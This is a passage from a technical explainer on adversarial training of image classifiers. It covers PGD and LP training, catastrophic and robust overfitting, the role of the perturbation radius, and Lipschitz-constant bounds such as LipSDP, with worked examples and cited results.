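The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, taken at the worst input, is also the gradient of the worst-case loss, because after a very small change in the weights, searching again for the worst input would make no first-order difference to the loss.

PGD training does not meet these conditions because ReLUs have kinks, where the gradient is not continuous. Mądry and colleagues reply that the kinks make up a vanishingly small part of the space, and that training should never land exactly on one. That is plausible for large networks, but the search in the example does end on a kink, since x₁−x₂ = 0 at (0.2, 0.2).

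PGD also finds only a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues argue that the theorem still holds for an attacker confined to a smaller set in which PGD's answer is the worst point. The update then lowers the loss against this weaker attacker, which is useful but gives little information about the full worst case. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply when the search is inexact, but justifies the update because it works in practice.

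A more serious problem arises when several inputs tie for the highest loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which a step against the nonzero gradient at one of these inputs raises the worst-case loss, however small the learning rate. This contradicts a corollary derived by Mądry and colleagues, according to which a small enough step of this kind lowers the worst-case loss.

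The two-input example has tied worst cases, since the margin is 0.3 along the whole right edge. Suppose training changes only the hidden weights and PGD has ended at (0.2, 0.2). Only the first hidden unit is active there, so the update shrinks its weights, say from (1, 1) to (0.9, 0.9). The margin at this corner rises to 0.34, but at (0.2, −0.2) it is still 0.3, so the worst-case loss is unchanged. Training can lower that loss only once a later search ends elsewhere on the edge.

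Latorre and colleagues propose a corrected direction, which helped networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation become robust faster early in training. Ordinary PGD training still did better for networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, which they say current theory cannot explain.

The theory is simpler when the loss is a convex function of the weights, as it is for a linear classifier. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) shows that the update in this case is a subgradient step, the standard generalisation of a gradient step to convex functions with kinks. For deep networks the evidence is mostly empirical. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss at the perturbed inputs fell steadily throughout training.

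### Does the search find the worst input?

Mądry and colleagues tested the search by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. This held for both ordinarily trained and PGD-trained networks, although the losses were much lower after PGD training.

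The runs ended at different points, about as far apart as random points in the ball would be. The loss dipped along the line between two end points, so these were separate peaks of similar height. Mądry and colleagues conjecture from this that no gradient-based attack will find much worse inputs than PGD does, and that a network robust to PGD is therefore robust to all such attacks.

The experiment cannot rule out an isolated input with a much higher loss, which an attacker could use if they knew where to look. For example, if PGD reaches a peak only when 20 particular pixels each start in the correct half of their range, the starting points that lead to it make up 1/2²⁰ of the ball, or about one in a million. 100,000 random starts would miss all of them about 91% of the time. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so the region could be much smaller.

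Some indirect evidence suggests that such peaks are rare in PGD-trained networks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that verifiers had confirmed the robustness of small networks trained this way, and that nobody had broken the larger ones in public challenges by 2020. Proving that a particular large network is robust still requires a certificate.

### Small networks can collapse to one class

PGD training needs a larger network than ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues started with a small convolutional network for MNIST, with 2 and 4 filters in its convolutional layers and 64 units in a fully connected layer, and repeatedly doubled its size. At ε = 0.3, small networks trained with PGD predicted the same class for every image, even though networks of the same size were accurate after ordinary training. As the networks grew, the loss at the PGD inputs fell.

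An ordinary classifier only has to separate the training images by class, while a robust one has to separate the whole boxes of allowed perturbations around them, which may require a much more complicated boundary.

The loss function also helps explain the collapse. A network that ignores its input and gives all ten digits the same score has a cross-entropy of log 10 ≈ 2.30 on every image, under every perturbation. If a small network cannot get its average worst-case loss below 2.30, ignoring the image minimizes that loss. Such a network is also perfectly robust and has a Lipschitz constant of zero, so robustness and a small Lipschitz constant are not worth much without accuracy.

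Size still matters well beyond this extreme. According to *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), robust accuracy depends much more on a network's size and design than clean accuracy does.

### What the search costs

An ordinary weight update takes one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute its gradient. Each PGD step adds another forward and backward pass, so an update with 7 steps takes about 8 times as much computation as an ordinary one, and an update with 40 steps about 41 times as much. Wong and Kolter estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much for LP training, mostly because of the limits l and u, which PGD does not need.

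In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) list a training time of 4,966 minutes, or about 83 hours, for the original CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. They completed 7-step PGD training in 69 minutes with a different network, a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic.

### One-step training and catastrophic overfitting

The fastest version of the search, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε from the original image. Training with FGSM takes only about twice as much computation as ordinary training, but it can fail completely against PGD. A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM had 95.1% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD.

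Wong, Rice and Kolter found that a random starting point made one-step training effective. With this start and a step slightly larger than ε, the model reached 46.06% accuracy under a strong PGD attack after 12 minutes of training, compared with 50.69% for their 7-step training. Without the random start, accuracy under PGD was 0.00%. They observed that robustness grew and then vanished within a single epoch (one pass through the training data), and named this catastrophic overfitting.

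Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked such a collapse on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. At the same time, the gradient began to vary sharply within the ball. They measured this by the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within ε. The cosine is 1 if the loss is linear there and about 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. Once it falls, the network has learned gradient masking, so a single step no longer leads to a damaging input and the network trains on nearly harmless images.

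They also showed that the random start works because it shortens the average perturbation, not because it is random. The gradient is a better guide over shorter distances. At ε = 8/255, FGSM training without any randomness but with a step of 7/255 did almost as well, at 45.35% compared with 45.60% with the random start. The random start stops working at larger radii. At ε = 10/255, accuracy under PGD was again 0%. In longer training runs, according to *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start only delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

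LP training cannot fail in this way, because it involves no search that a network could mislead.

### Current explanations and remedies

Pan (2026) studied the collapse in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeating FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and saving the weights every 100 batches, along with a running average that favours recent values. Within 100 batches, accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept a PGD accuracy of 44–46% throughout.

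Pan then measured the loss along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but 69–77% of the robustness disappeared. Because the training loss hardly differs between the robust and the collapsed network, almost nothing drives gradient descent back to the robust one.

Other work describes the collapse differently. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network forgets features that several classes share. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) attributes the collapse to excessive memorisation of training patterns. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the perturbation to the trigger of a backdoor attack, a pattern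 to which the network has learned a fixed response. These accounts may well be compatible with Pan's, which explains why training does not recover but covers less of what the network has learned.

*SORA* (2026) sorts most remedies into three groups: adding randomness, adding a loss term that penalises undesirable behaviour, and adapting the step size. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, is in the second group and penalises differences in gradient direction across the ball.

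In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty methods with the same network, training schedule and data. On CIFAR-10, the best one-step methods came within about half a percentage point of the best PGD training's accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, in roughly 40% of PGD training's time. GradAlign took 5,612 seconds, nearly three times as long as plain FGSM training and not much less than the 6,954 seconds for PGD training.

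Reliability is still a weakness. One method, ELLE, had AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 that varied across three runs with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. NuAT was among the best methods on CIFAR-10 but reached only 14.41% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where PGD training with averaged weights reached 26.90%.

Pan's remedy is to check accuracy under PGD on held-out images after every epoch and reset the weights to their running average if accuracy has dropped by more than 8 points. A one-step method that collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without the reset did not collapse in any of four runs with it. Pan calculates that no collapses in four runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 53%. The reset does not work for plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights eventually drift as well.

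### Robust overfitting

Multi-step PGD training largely avoids catastrophic overfitting, but it can still overfit gradually. After a certain point, further training keeps lowering the loss on perturbed training images while accuracy on perturbed test images falls. *Does Order Matter* (2026) calls this robust overfitting and notes that robust learning can require far more labelled data than ordinary learning, even in simple models of the data.

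In robust overfitting, PGD still finds damaging inputs around the training images and the network learns to resist them, but this resistance carries over less and less to new images. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* names two suspected causes: the network memorises training images that are hard to classify robustly, and it settles at weights where small changes raise the loss sharply. The cross-class explanation of catastrophic overfitting also covers robust overfitting, with the network forgetting the shared features gradually instead of all at once.

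The usual remedies are stopping training early and averaging the weights, but both help only partly. Pan and Yao's results suggest that averaging helps considerably even after early stopping. They always kept the checkpoint that did best on held-out images under PGD, and averaging still raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training on CIFAR-10 from 44.33% to 50.49%. It also made training about 1% longer and lowered clean accuracy from 85.35% to 82.36%.

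## What does the perturbation parameter ε set, and why does raising it lower the Lipschitz constant?

In both LP and PGD training, the perturbation radius ε also acts as the weight of a penalty on the network's slopes. This is the main reason to expect a larger ε to lower the Lipschitz constant. Treating ε as a penalty weight is exact for two-class linear classifiers but only approximate for deep networks, and in some simple cases a larger ε raises the constant.

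### Units and typical values

The size of the perturbation that ε allows depends on the pixel scale. MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.3 lets an attacker change each pixel by up to 30% of its full range. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues give ε as 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is 8/255, or about 0.031, on a scale of 0 to 1.

| Images | ε on the 0–1 scale | ε on the 0–255 scale | Training method |
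|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 25.5 | LP |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 76.5 | LP and PGD |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 0.01 | 2.55 | LP |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.008 | 2 | LP |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 8 | LP and PGD |

The largest MNIST radius is almost ten times the largest CIFAR-10 radius. This is possible because most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 removes many perturbations. Mądry and colleagues point out that no classifier can withstand an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5, because that attacker can turn any image uniformly grey.

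### Training settings that depend on ε

In PGD training, the number and size of the steps have to suit the radius ε. Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 at ε = 0.3 on MNIST, so a pixel can move at most 0.4 within a permitted range 0.6 wide. If the best direction for a pixel never changes during the search, the pixel reaches the edge of its range from two thirds of the possible random starting values. On CIFAR-10 they took 7 steps of 2 at ε = 8, so a pixel can move at most 14 within a range of 16, and it reaches the edge from seven eighths of the starting values. Raising ε without changing the steps would make the search cover a smaller share of the box and underestimate the worst-case loss.

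LP training has a different difficulty in that its bound loosens as ε grows. Wong and Kolter drew the relaxed sets for small random networks at radii of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. The relaxed set nearly matched the true one at 0.05 but was much larger at 0.25. A larger radius widens the gap between the limits l and u, so more units become unstable and their triangles grow.

The usual remedy is to raise ε gradually, as described earlier for Wong and Kolter's network. Wong and colleagues started lower, at 0.01 on MNIST and 0.001 on CIFAR-10, and reached the target radius after 20 of 60 passes through the data. They began reducing the learning rate only after that, halving it every 10 passes.

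### Testing beyond the training radius

Neither loss includes inputs outside the ball, so we have no reason to expect much protection there. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network at ε = 0.3 and attacked it over a range of radii. Its accuracy held for radii up to 0.3 and dropped sharply soon after. Similarly, the certificates for Wong and Kolter's LP-trained MNIST network extended only to about its training radius.

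The threshold filters described earlier probably explain the PGD-trained network's sudden drop. A threshold slightly above 0.3 protects black pixels during training at 0.3, but once the test radius exceeds that threshold, an attacker can push all the black background pixels above it at once.

### The same ε asks more of LP training

In the two-input example, the exact worst-case margin at the origin is 0.7 − 2ε, but the LP bound is 0.7 − 3ε. LP training at ε = 0.2 is therefore as strict at the origin as training on the exact worst case at ε = 0.3, since both expressions equal 0.1.

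The stricter LP bound pushes the weights down further. Multiplying all the hidden weights by s makes the exact worst-case margin 0.7 − 2sε and the LP bound 0.7 − 3sε. At ε = 0.3, the original weights (s = 1) give an exact worst-case margin of 0.1. To guarantee the same 0.1 with the LP bound, s has to fall to 2/3, which reduces the margin's Lipschitz constant from 2 to 1.33.

Comparing the Lipschitz constants of an LP-trained and a PGD-trained network at equal ε can therefore be misleading, because part of any difference may come from the looseness of the LP bound, which makes the effective radius larger.

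### The exact penalty for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier with two classes, the margin is m(x) = wᵀx + b, where w is the correct class's weight vector minus the rival's. As with the first-layer limits in LP training, the most an attacker can take away is ε‖w‖₁, so

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} m(x+\delta) = m(x) - \epsilon\|w\|_1 .$$

Both methods arrive at exactly this value. The gradient has the same sign everywhere, so PGD walks straight to the worst corner of the box if it has enough steps. LP has no ReLUs to relax, so its dual bound has no triangle term and is exact. With cross-entropy, both methods therefore minimise

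$$\log\big(1 + e^{-m(x) + \epsilon\|w\|_1}\big).$$

The norm ‖w‖₁ is also the margin's Lipschitz constant with respect to the ℓ∞ norm on inputs, because |wᵀδ| ≤ ‖w‖₁‖δ‖∞, with equality at the worst corner of the ℓ∞ ball. The worst-case perturbation therefore reduces the margin by ε for each unit of the Lipschitz constant. Wong and Kolter trace the link between robustness and an ℓ1 penalty in linear models to a 2015 paper by Ian Goodfellow and co-authors.

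This penalty changes which pixels the classifier uses. Suppose pixel j favours the correct class by the same amount sⱼ on every image, so a weight of the right sign adds |wⱼ|sⱼ to the margin. The attacker can remove ε|wⱼ|, which leaves |wⱼ|(sⱼ − ε). If sⱼ is below ε, any nonzero weight on the pixel lowers the margin under attack, so the best weight is zero.

If an image has one strong pixel with s = 0.5 and 100 weak ones with s = 0.05, a classifier whose weights all have size 1 has a clean margin of 5.5 and a Lipschitz constant of 101. At ε = 0.1, its worst-case margin is 5.5 − 0.1 × 101 = −4.6. A classifier that uses only the strong pixel, also with weight 1, has a clean margin of 0.5, but its Lipschitz constant is 1 and its worst-case margin is 0.4. Robust training favors the second classifier because it has far more clean margin per unit of Lipschitz constant.

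### A larger ε can also raise the weights

The penalty is inside the loss, whereas ordinary ℓ1 regularisation adds its penalty to the loss. This placement affects the overall size of the weights. For example, a classifier might have a single input, where the input and label are each 1 or −1 and agree on most examples but not all. With a positive weight w and no constant term, the worst-case margin is w(1−ε) when they agree and −w(1+ε) when they disagree. Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives the best weight, which here is also the Lipschitz constant.

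| ε | Best weight if the input agrees with the label on 90% of examples | Best weight if it agrees on 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| 0.2 | 2.12 | 5.22 |
| 0.5 | 1.63 | 6.93 |
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 9.34 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 11.51 |

The weight on the less reliable input falls as ε rises, as expected from the penalty argument. It reaches zero at ε = 0.8, although the sign of that input would still classify 90% of examples correctly under any perturbation smaller than 1. Training therefore over-regularises the classifier even without a relaxation, because cross-entropy assigns a large loss to a few confident errors.

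For the more reliable input, the weight more than doubles over the same range. A larger ε shrinks the worst-case margin on the 99% of examples that the classifier gets right, and a larger weight restores it. The errors are too rare to reverse this effect until ε is close to 0.9. The weight then falls, and it is zero from ε = 0.98 onwards.

So even for a linear classifier, a larger ε does not always lower the Lipschitz constant. It favours weights that give a larger margin relative to the Lipschitz constant, but the overall scale of the weights can increase or decrease.

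### The LP penalty in a two-layer network

With one hidden layer, the dual bound contains the same kind of penalty. Wong and colleagues write it as

$$\epsilon\,\|W_1 D_1 W_2\|_1,$$

where W₁ and W₂ are the weights of the two layers and D₁ holds the hidden units' multipliers from the backward pass. Without D₁, the product would give the slopes of a purely linear network. With it, the norm is the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of a linear network in which each unstable ReLU passes on only part of its input.

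This term alone can understate the real slope. In the two-input example, it equals ε × 1, while the margin falls at a rate of 2 in its steepest region. The triangles account for the rest, and their cost also depends on the weights. Let a hidden unit have input weights w and an unperturbed input ẑ, and let r = ε‖w‖₁ be the most an attacker can change that input. Then l = ẑ − r and u = ẑ + r. If the unit is unstable and an attacker gains from a high output, its triangle costs

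$$\frac{-l\,u}{u-l} = \frac{r^2-\hat z^2}{2r}$$

for each unit of backward value arriving at it. The cost is greatest at ẑ = 0, where it equals ε‖w‖₁/2, and it vanishes when ẑ is at least r away from zero. In the example, the two triangles together cost 2ε, which brings the total penalty to 3ε.

Raising x₂ raises the input of one hidden unit and lowers that of the other, so its effects cancel in ‖W₁D₁W₂‖₁. They do not cancel in the triangle term, which adds up each unit's weights separately, including those on x₂. LP training therefore rewards shrinking some weights that a real attacker could not exploit to the same extent.

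### Over-regularisation

Wong and colleagues report that the penalty typically over-regularises their networks, so much that many weights and whole filters become exactly zero. Wong and Kolter had seen the same in their MNIST network at ε = 0.1, where the filters in both convolutional layers were very sparse and some were entirely zero. They attribute the sparsity to the ℓ1 term. In the third hidden layer, 90% of the units stayed inactive under every permitted perturbation. Such a unit has a multiplier of 0 and no triangle, so it adds nothing to the penalty, but it doesn't help classify the input either.

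If the penalty stops a network from using its capacity, extra capacity should help less as ε rises. Wong and colleagues' results fit this prediction. Their large MNIST network has 28,064 hidden units and their small one has 4,804. For CIFAR-10, the large network has 62,464 and the small one has 6,244.

| Images and ε | Certified accuracy, small network | Certified accuracy, large network |
|---|---|---|
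| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.01% | 96.33% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 56.90% | 54.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 47.25% | 53.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 20.75% | 16.57% |

On both datasets, the large network does better than the small one at the smaller radius and worse at the larger radius. Over-regularisation could explain this, but so could depth, because the large networks have more layers and the LP bound loosens as depth increases. The type of network also matters, since a still larger residual network did slightly better than the small one at 8/255, with 21.78%.

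Wong and colleagues use cascades to address over-regularisation. They train one network, remove the training images it can certify, and train the next network on the rest, so each network has a smaller task. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, a cascade of residual networks raised certified accuracy from 53.89% to 63.59%, while clean accuracy fell from 68.28% to 64.07%.

The penalty can be useful at a small radius. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) compares LP training and related methods with training on interval bounds. At small ε on MNIST, interval training gave worse certified accuracy because, according to the paper, it overfits, while linear relaxations implicitly regularise the weight matrices. At larger ε, interval training did significantly better, which the paper attributes to a lack of over-regularisation. This could explain why a looser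 bound can train a better network.

PGD training also produces sparse filters, such as the single-pixel filters in the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. The LP relaxation cannot have caused those, so some of the sparsity probably comes from the worst-case objective.

### PGD training as a gradient penalty

The loss of PGD training has no explicit penalty term, but one appears if the loss is nearly linear within the ball. The best sign step then gives

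$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta) \;\approx\; L(x) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1 .$$

With two classes and cross-entropy, the chain rule splits the gradient norm into two factors:

$$\|\nabla_x L\|_1 = p\,\|\nabla_x m\|_1, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}} .$$

Here p is the probability that the network gives to the wrong class, and ‖∇ₓm‖₁ is the margin's slope at the image, again with the ℓ∞ norm for the input. PGD training therefore penalises a steep margin at the training images, most strongly at those the network classifies with low confidence.

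At the point (0.1, 0) in the two-input example, the margin is 0.5, p is 0.378 and the slope is 2, so the gradient norm is 0.755. For ε = 0.1, the approximation gives a worst-case loss of 0.474 + 0.076 = 0.550. The exact value is 0.554.

The approximation can also miss an attack completely. At (−0.05, 0), both ReLUs are off and the gradient is zero, so the formula gives no penalty at any radius. But at ε = 0.2, an attacker can reach (0.15, 0) and lower the margin from 0.7 to 0.4. PGD finds this attack from many of its random starts, and its loss then depends on slopes elsewhere in the ball. The gradient penalty therefore describes PGD training fairly well at small radii but poorly at large radii, where the network bends more within the ball.

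Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, develop the link into an equivalence. Near an image x, a ReLU network is linear, so f(x+δ) − f(x) = Jδ, where J now stands for the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of all the scores at x. The operator norm of J is the largest factor by which it can stretch a perturbation:

$$\|J\|_{p,q} = \max_{\|v\|_p = 1}\|Jv\|_q .$$

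‖J‖ₚ,q is the Lipschitz constant of the linear piece around x, with inputs measured in the ℓp norm and scores in the ℓq norm. Within this piece, a perturbation of size ε can move the scores by at most ε‖J‖ₚ,q. Training against an attacker that maximises this movement therefore penalises the local Lipschitz constant directly, with weight proportional to ε.

Roth and colleagues also show that the steps of the attack closely resemble the power method, a standard algorithm for finding a matrix's largest singular value. Each step multiplies a vector by the Jacobian J and then by its transpose. In their experiments, adversarial perturbations lined up with the directions that J stretches most, and adversarial training reduced J's singular values.

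The equivalence does not fully cover the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, because their attacker maximises cross-entropy rather than the distance the scores move. Cross-entropy introduces the factor p, which can make the penalty disappear even if the slope does not fall.

### Steep slopes between the classes

The penalties derived above depend on how the network behaves at or near the training images, while the global Lipschitz constant depends on the network's steepest slope over all inputs. Roth and colleagues describe an ideal robust classifier that is almost constant around the images of each class and changes abruptly between classes. Its local Lipschitz constants near the data are close to zero, but its global constant is very large.

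A larger ε can even force the global Lipschitz constant up. Suppose a filter looks at one pixel and must output 0 for black and 1 for white under every permitted perturbation. Black pixels can rise to ε and white ones can fall to 1 − ε, so the output must climb from 0 to 1 over an interval of width 1 − 2ε. The filter's Lipschitz constant must therefore be at least 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.25 at ε = 0.1, 2.5 at ε = 0.3 and 10 at ε = 0.45. No such filter exists at ε = 0.5, because black and white pixels can both become the same grey.

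The first layer of the PGD-trained MNIST network has filters of roughly this kind. Mądry and colleagues also found that the second layer's weights covered a much wider range than in an ordinarily trained network. These large weights suggest that training achieved robustness partly through flat regions around the data rather than by shrinking every weight, though they do not prove that the whole network is steep.

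### Inflated scores

As the earlier example showed, multiplying all scores by a constant t can lower the worst-case loss while raising the Lipschitz constant. The gradient penalty does little to prevent this. At (0.1, 0), setting t = 10 multiplies the slope by ten, but p falls from 0.378 to 0.0067, so the gradient norm drops from 0.755 to 0.134.

A pure gradient penalty would favor this inflation even where the network is unsafe. At ε = 0.3, an attacker can push the margin at (0.1, 0) down to −0.1. As t increases from 1 to 10, the first-order estimate of the worst-case loss falls from 0.70 to 0.05, but the true value rises from 0.74 to 1.31. PGD training avoids this error as long as its search succeeds, because the sign step ignores the gradient's size and the weight update uses the loss at the input the search reaches.

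Both methods do reward inflation at images they count as safe, because scaling by t also multiplies the exact worst-case margin and the LP bound by t. If that value is positive, a larger t lowers the loss. If it is negative, a smaller t does. The two methods can therefore push in opposite directions at the same ε. At the origin of the example with ε = 0.3, the exact margin is 0.1 and the LP bound is −0.2:

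| Factor t | Exact worst-case loss | LP loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.688 | 0.703 |
| 1 | 0.644 | 0.798 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 2.127 |

LP training would shrink these scores until the hidden weights changed enough to make the bound positive. This may also be why training can get stuck if ε is too large at the start. With random weights, most bounds are negative, and shrinking all the scores towards zero is an easy way to lower the loss.

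During training, images with positive worst-case margins push the scale of the network's scores up and those with negative margins push it down, so the scale settles where the two effects balance. If the network can make the margin positive for every training image, larger scores keep lowering the loss throughout training. As ε rises, the network cannot keep the margin positive for as many images, and beyond some point the scores shrink. Fazlyab and colleagues saw the Lipschitz constant fall with ε in networks with a single hidden layer of 50 units, and accuracy fell at the same values of ε. Part of the decline in the Lipschitz constant therefore probably reflects scores shrinking because the networks were too small to keep those margins positive.

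## What Lipschitz constants do the trained networks have?

Fazlyab and colleagues found that LP training and PGD training both gave MNIST networks lower Lipschitz bounds than ordinary training did, but they do not say which method lowered the bounds more. Other measurements show that PGD training also reduces the steepness of networks near test images by a factor of about 4 to 112. All of these values are bounds or estimates, because computing the exact constant is NP-hard.

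### Bounds from the weight matrices

A network with one hidden layer computes

$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 .$$

The norm ‖W‖₂ of a weight matrix is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector's Euclidean length. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the network cannot stretch a perturbation by more than the product ‖W₂‖₂‖W₁‖₂. For a deeper network, the bound is the product of all the layers' norms. In the two-input example, both matrices have norm √2, so the product is 2, which equals the true Lipschitz constant.

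The product of the layers' norms usually overestimates the network's Lipschitz constant, because the direction that one layer stretches most may not be the one that the next layer stretches most. In the network ReLU(2x₁) + 2ReLU(x₂), the first layer stretches x₁ more, but the second gives more weight to the unit that x₂ feeds. The product of the norms is 2 × √5 ≈ 4.47, but the largest gradient is (2, 2), which has length ≈ 2.83.

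Multiplying the matrices first and then taking the norm gives a smaller number, ‖W₂W₁‖₂. This would be the network's exact constant if every ReLU passed its input on unchanged. Fazlyab and colleagues used it as a "naive lower bound" in the preprint of their paper but left it out of the main text of the conference version. It can exceed the true constant of a ReLU network. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its constant is 1, but its weight matrices multiply to 2.

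For a network with one hidden layer, ½‖W₂W₁‖₂ is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Far enough from the origin in a typical direction, some units are active, and at the opposite point exactly the other units are active. The Jacobians at these two points add up to W₂W₁, so at least one has norm ½‖W₂W₁‖₂ or more.

### How LipSDP works

LipSDP takes into account how the layers fit together. Suppose two inputs differ by Δx. For each hidden unit, let Δu be the difference between the two values going into the ReLU, and Δz the difference between the two values coming out. LipSDP requires the activation function to satisfy a slope condition,

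$$\alpha \;\le\; \frac{\Delta z}{\Delta u} \;\le\; \beta ,$$

with α = 0 and β = 1 for a ReLU. An equivalent way to write this for a ReLU is Δz(Δu − Δz) ≥ 0.

The next step resembles the weak duality argument in LP training. LipSDP multiplies each unit's inequality by a nonnegative number tᵢ, adds them up, and looks for the smallest ρ for which

$$\|W_2\Delta z\|_2^2 \;-\; \rho\,\|\Delta x\|_2^2 \;+\; 2\sum_i t_i\,\Delta z_i(\Delta u_i-\Delta z_i) \;\le\; 0$$

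holds for all vectors Δx and Δz, where Δu = W₁Δx. In a real network the sum over the units is never negative, so the first two terms together cannot be positive. W₂Δz is the change in the scores, which means that the scores change by at most √ρ times the change in the input. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most √ρ.

If T is the diagonal matrix with the numbers tᵢ on its diagonal, the condition becomes the matrix inequality

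$$M(\rho,T)=\begin{bmatrix} -\rho I & W_1^\top T\\ T W_1 & -2T + W_2^\top W_2\end{bmatrix} \preceq 0 .$$

M ⪯ 0 means that vᵀMv ≤ 0 for every vector v. The unknowns ρ and T appear linearly in M, so minimising ρ is a semidefinite program, and a standard solver can find its global minimum. For deeper networks, the sum includes the hidden units of every layer.

In the two-input example, T = 2I and ρ = 4 satisfy the inequality. With Δx = (a, b) and Δz = (p, q), the left-hand side of the condition is

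$$(p+q)^2 - 4(a^2+b^2) + 4p(a+b-p) + 4q(a-b-q),$$

which simplifies to

$$-(2a-p-q)^2-(2b-p+q)^2-(p-q)^2 .$$

This is never positive, so LipSDP proves a bound of √4 = 2, which is exact.

With one hidden layer, the LipSDP bound is never larger than the product of the norms, because setting every tᵢ to ‖W₂‖₂² always satisfies the inequality with √ρ equal to that product. The bound is also never smaller than ‖W₂W₁‖₂, because the slope condition allows every unit to have slope 1 at once, which would make the network linear with that Lipschitz constant.

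The constants b₁ and b₂ do not appear in M, so two networks with the same weights get the same bound even if their units switch on at different inputs. If robust training lowers the LipSDP bound, it must do so by changing the weights. A network can create flat regions around the training images by shifting its thresholds, but this does not change the bound.

### The variants and their cost

Fazlyab and colleagues propose three variants, which differ in how many multipliers the solver optimizes. LipSDP-Neuron has one per hidden unit, as above. LipSDP-Layer has one per layer, which is faster but gives looser bounds. LipSDP-Network adds a multiplier for every pair of hidden units and was meant to be the most accurate.

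Three small networks show how the first two variants compare with the simpler bounds:

| Network | True constant | ‖W₂W₁‖₂ | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer | Product of norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-input example | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| ReLU(2x₁) + 2ReLU(x₂) | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 3.42 | 4.47 |
| ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

LipSDP-Neuron is exact for the second network because it can give the two units different multipliers. In the third network, one unit is always off when the other is on, but the slope condition constrains each unit separately and doesn't capture this dependence. LipSDP therefore overestimates the Lipschitz constant by a factor of 2.

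LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter Lipschitz bounds than two earlier methods, CPLip and SeqLip, on networks with five hidden layers and over 97% test accuracy on MNIST. Fazlyab and colleagues also used their bound to enclose the outputs of a small classifier for Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, when its input moved by up to 0.01. This enclosure was much tighter than those from CPLip and the product of norms.

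On a nine-core processor with 16 GB of memory, LipSDP-Neuron took about 12 minutes for a single hidden layer of 3,000 units, and LipSDP-Layer took about 8. For very deep networks, the method splits the layers into blocks, bounds each block separately and multiplies the bounds. LipSDP-Neuron handled 500 hidden layers of 100 units this way in about 12 minutes, though the multiplication brings back some of the looseness of the product of norms.

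### The error in LipSDP-Network

LipSDP-Network is wrong. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, disproved it with two counterexamples.

The variant assumes that the slope condition also holds for the difference between two units, so that (Δz₁ − Δz₂)/(Δu₁ − Δu₂) lies between 0 and 1. If the input of one ReLU rises from −1.5 to 0 and the input of another rises from 0 to 1, the inputs change by 1.5 and 1, and the outputs by 0 and 1. The ratio is then (0 − 1)/(1.5 − 1) = −2, so the assumption fails.

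The other counterexample is a complete network with one input and two hidden units. It uses tanh as its activation function, an S-shaped curve with slopes between 0 and 1. The network approximates the cosine function between −π/2 and π/2 to within 0.0843, so its Lipschitz constant is close to 1. LipSDP-Network accepts any positive ρ, however small, and so wrongly certifies that the network is almost constant. This happens because both hidden units have the same input weight, so Δu₁ − Δu₂ is always zero and the pair's term outweighs the change in the score.

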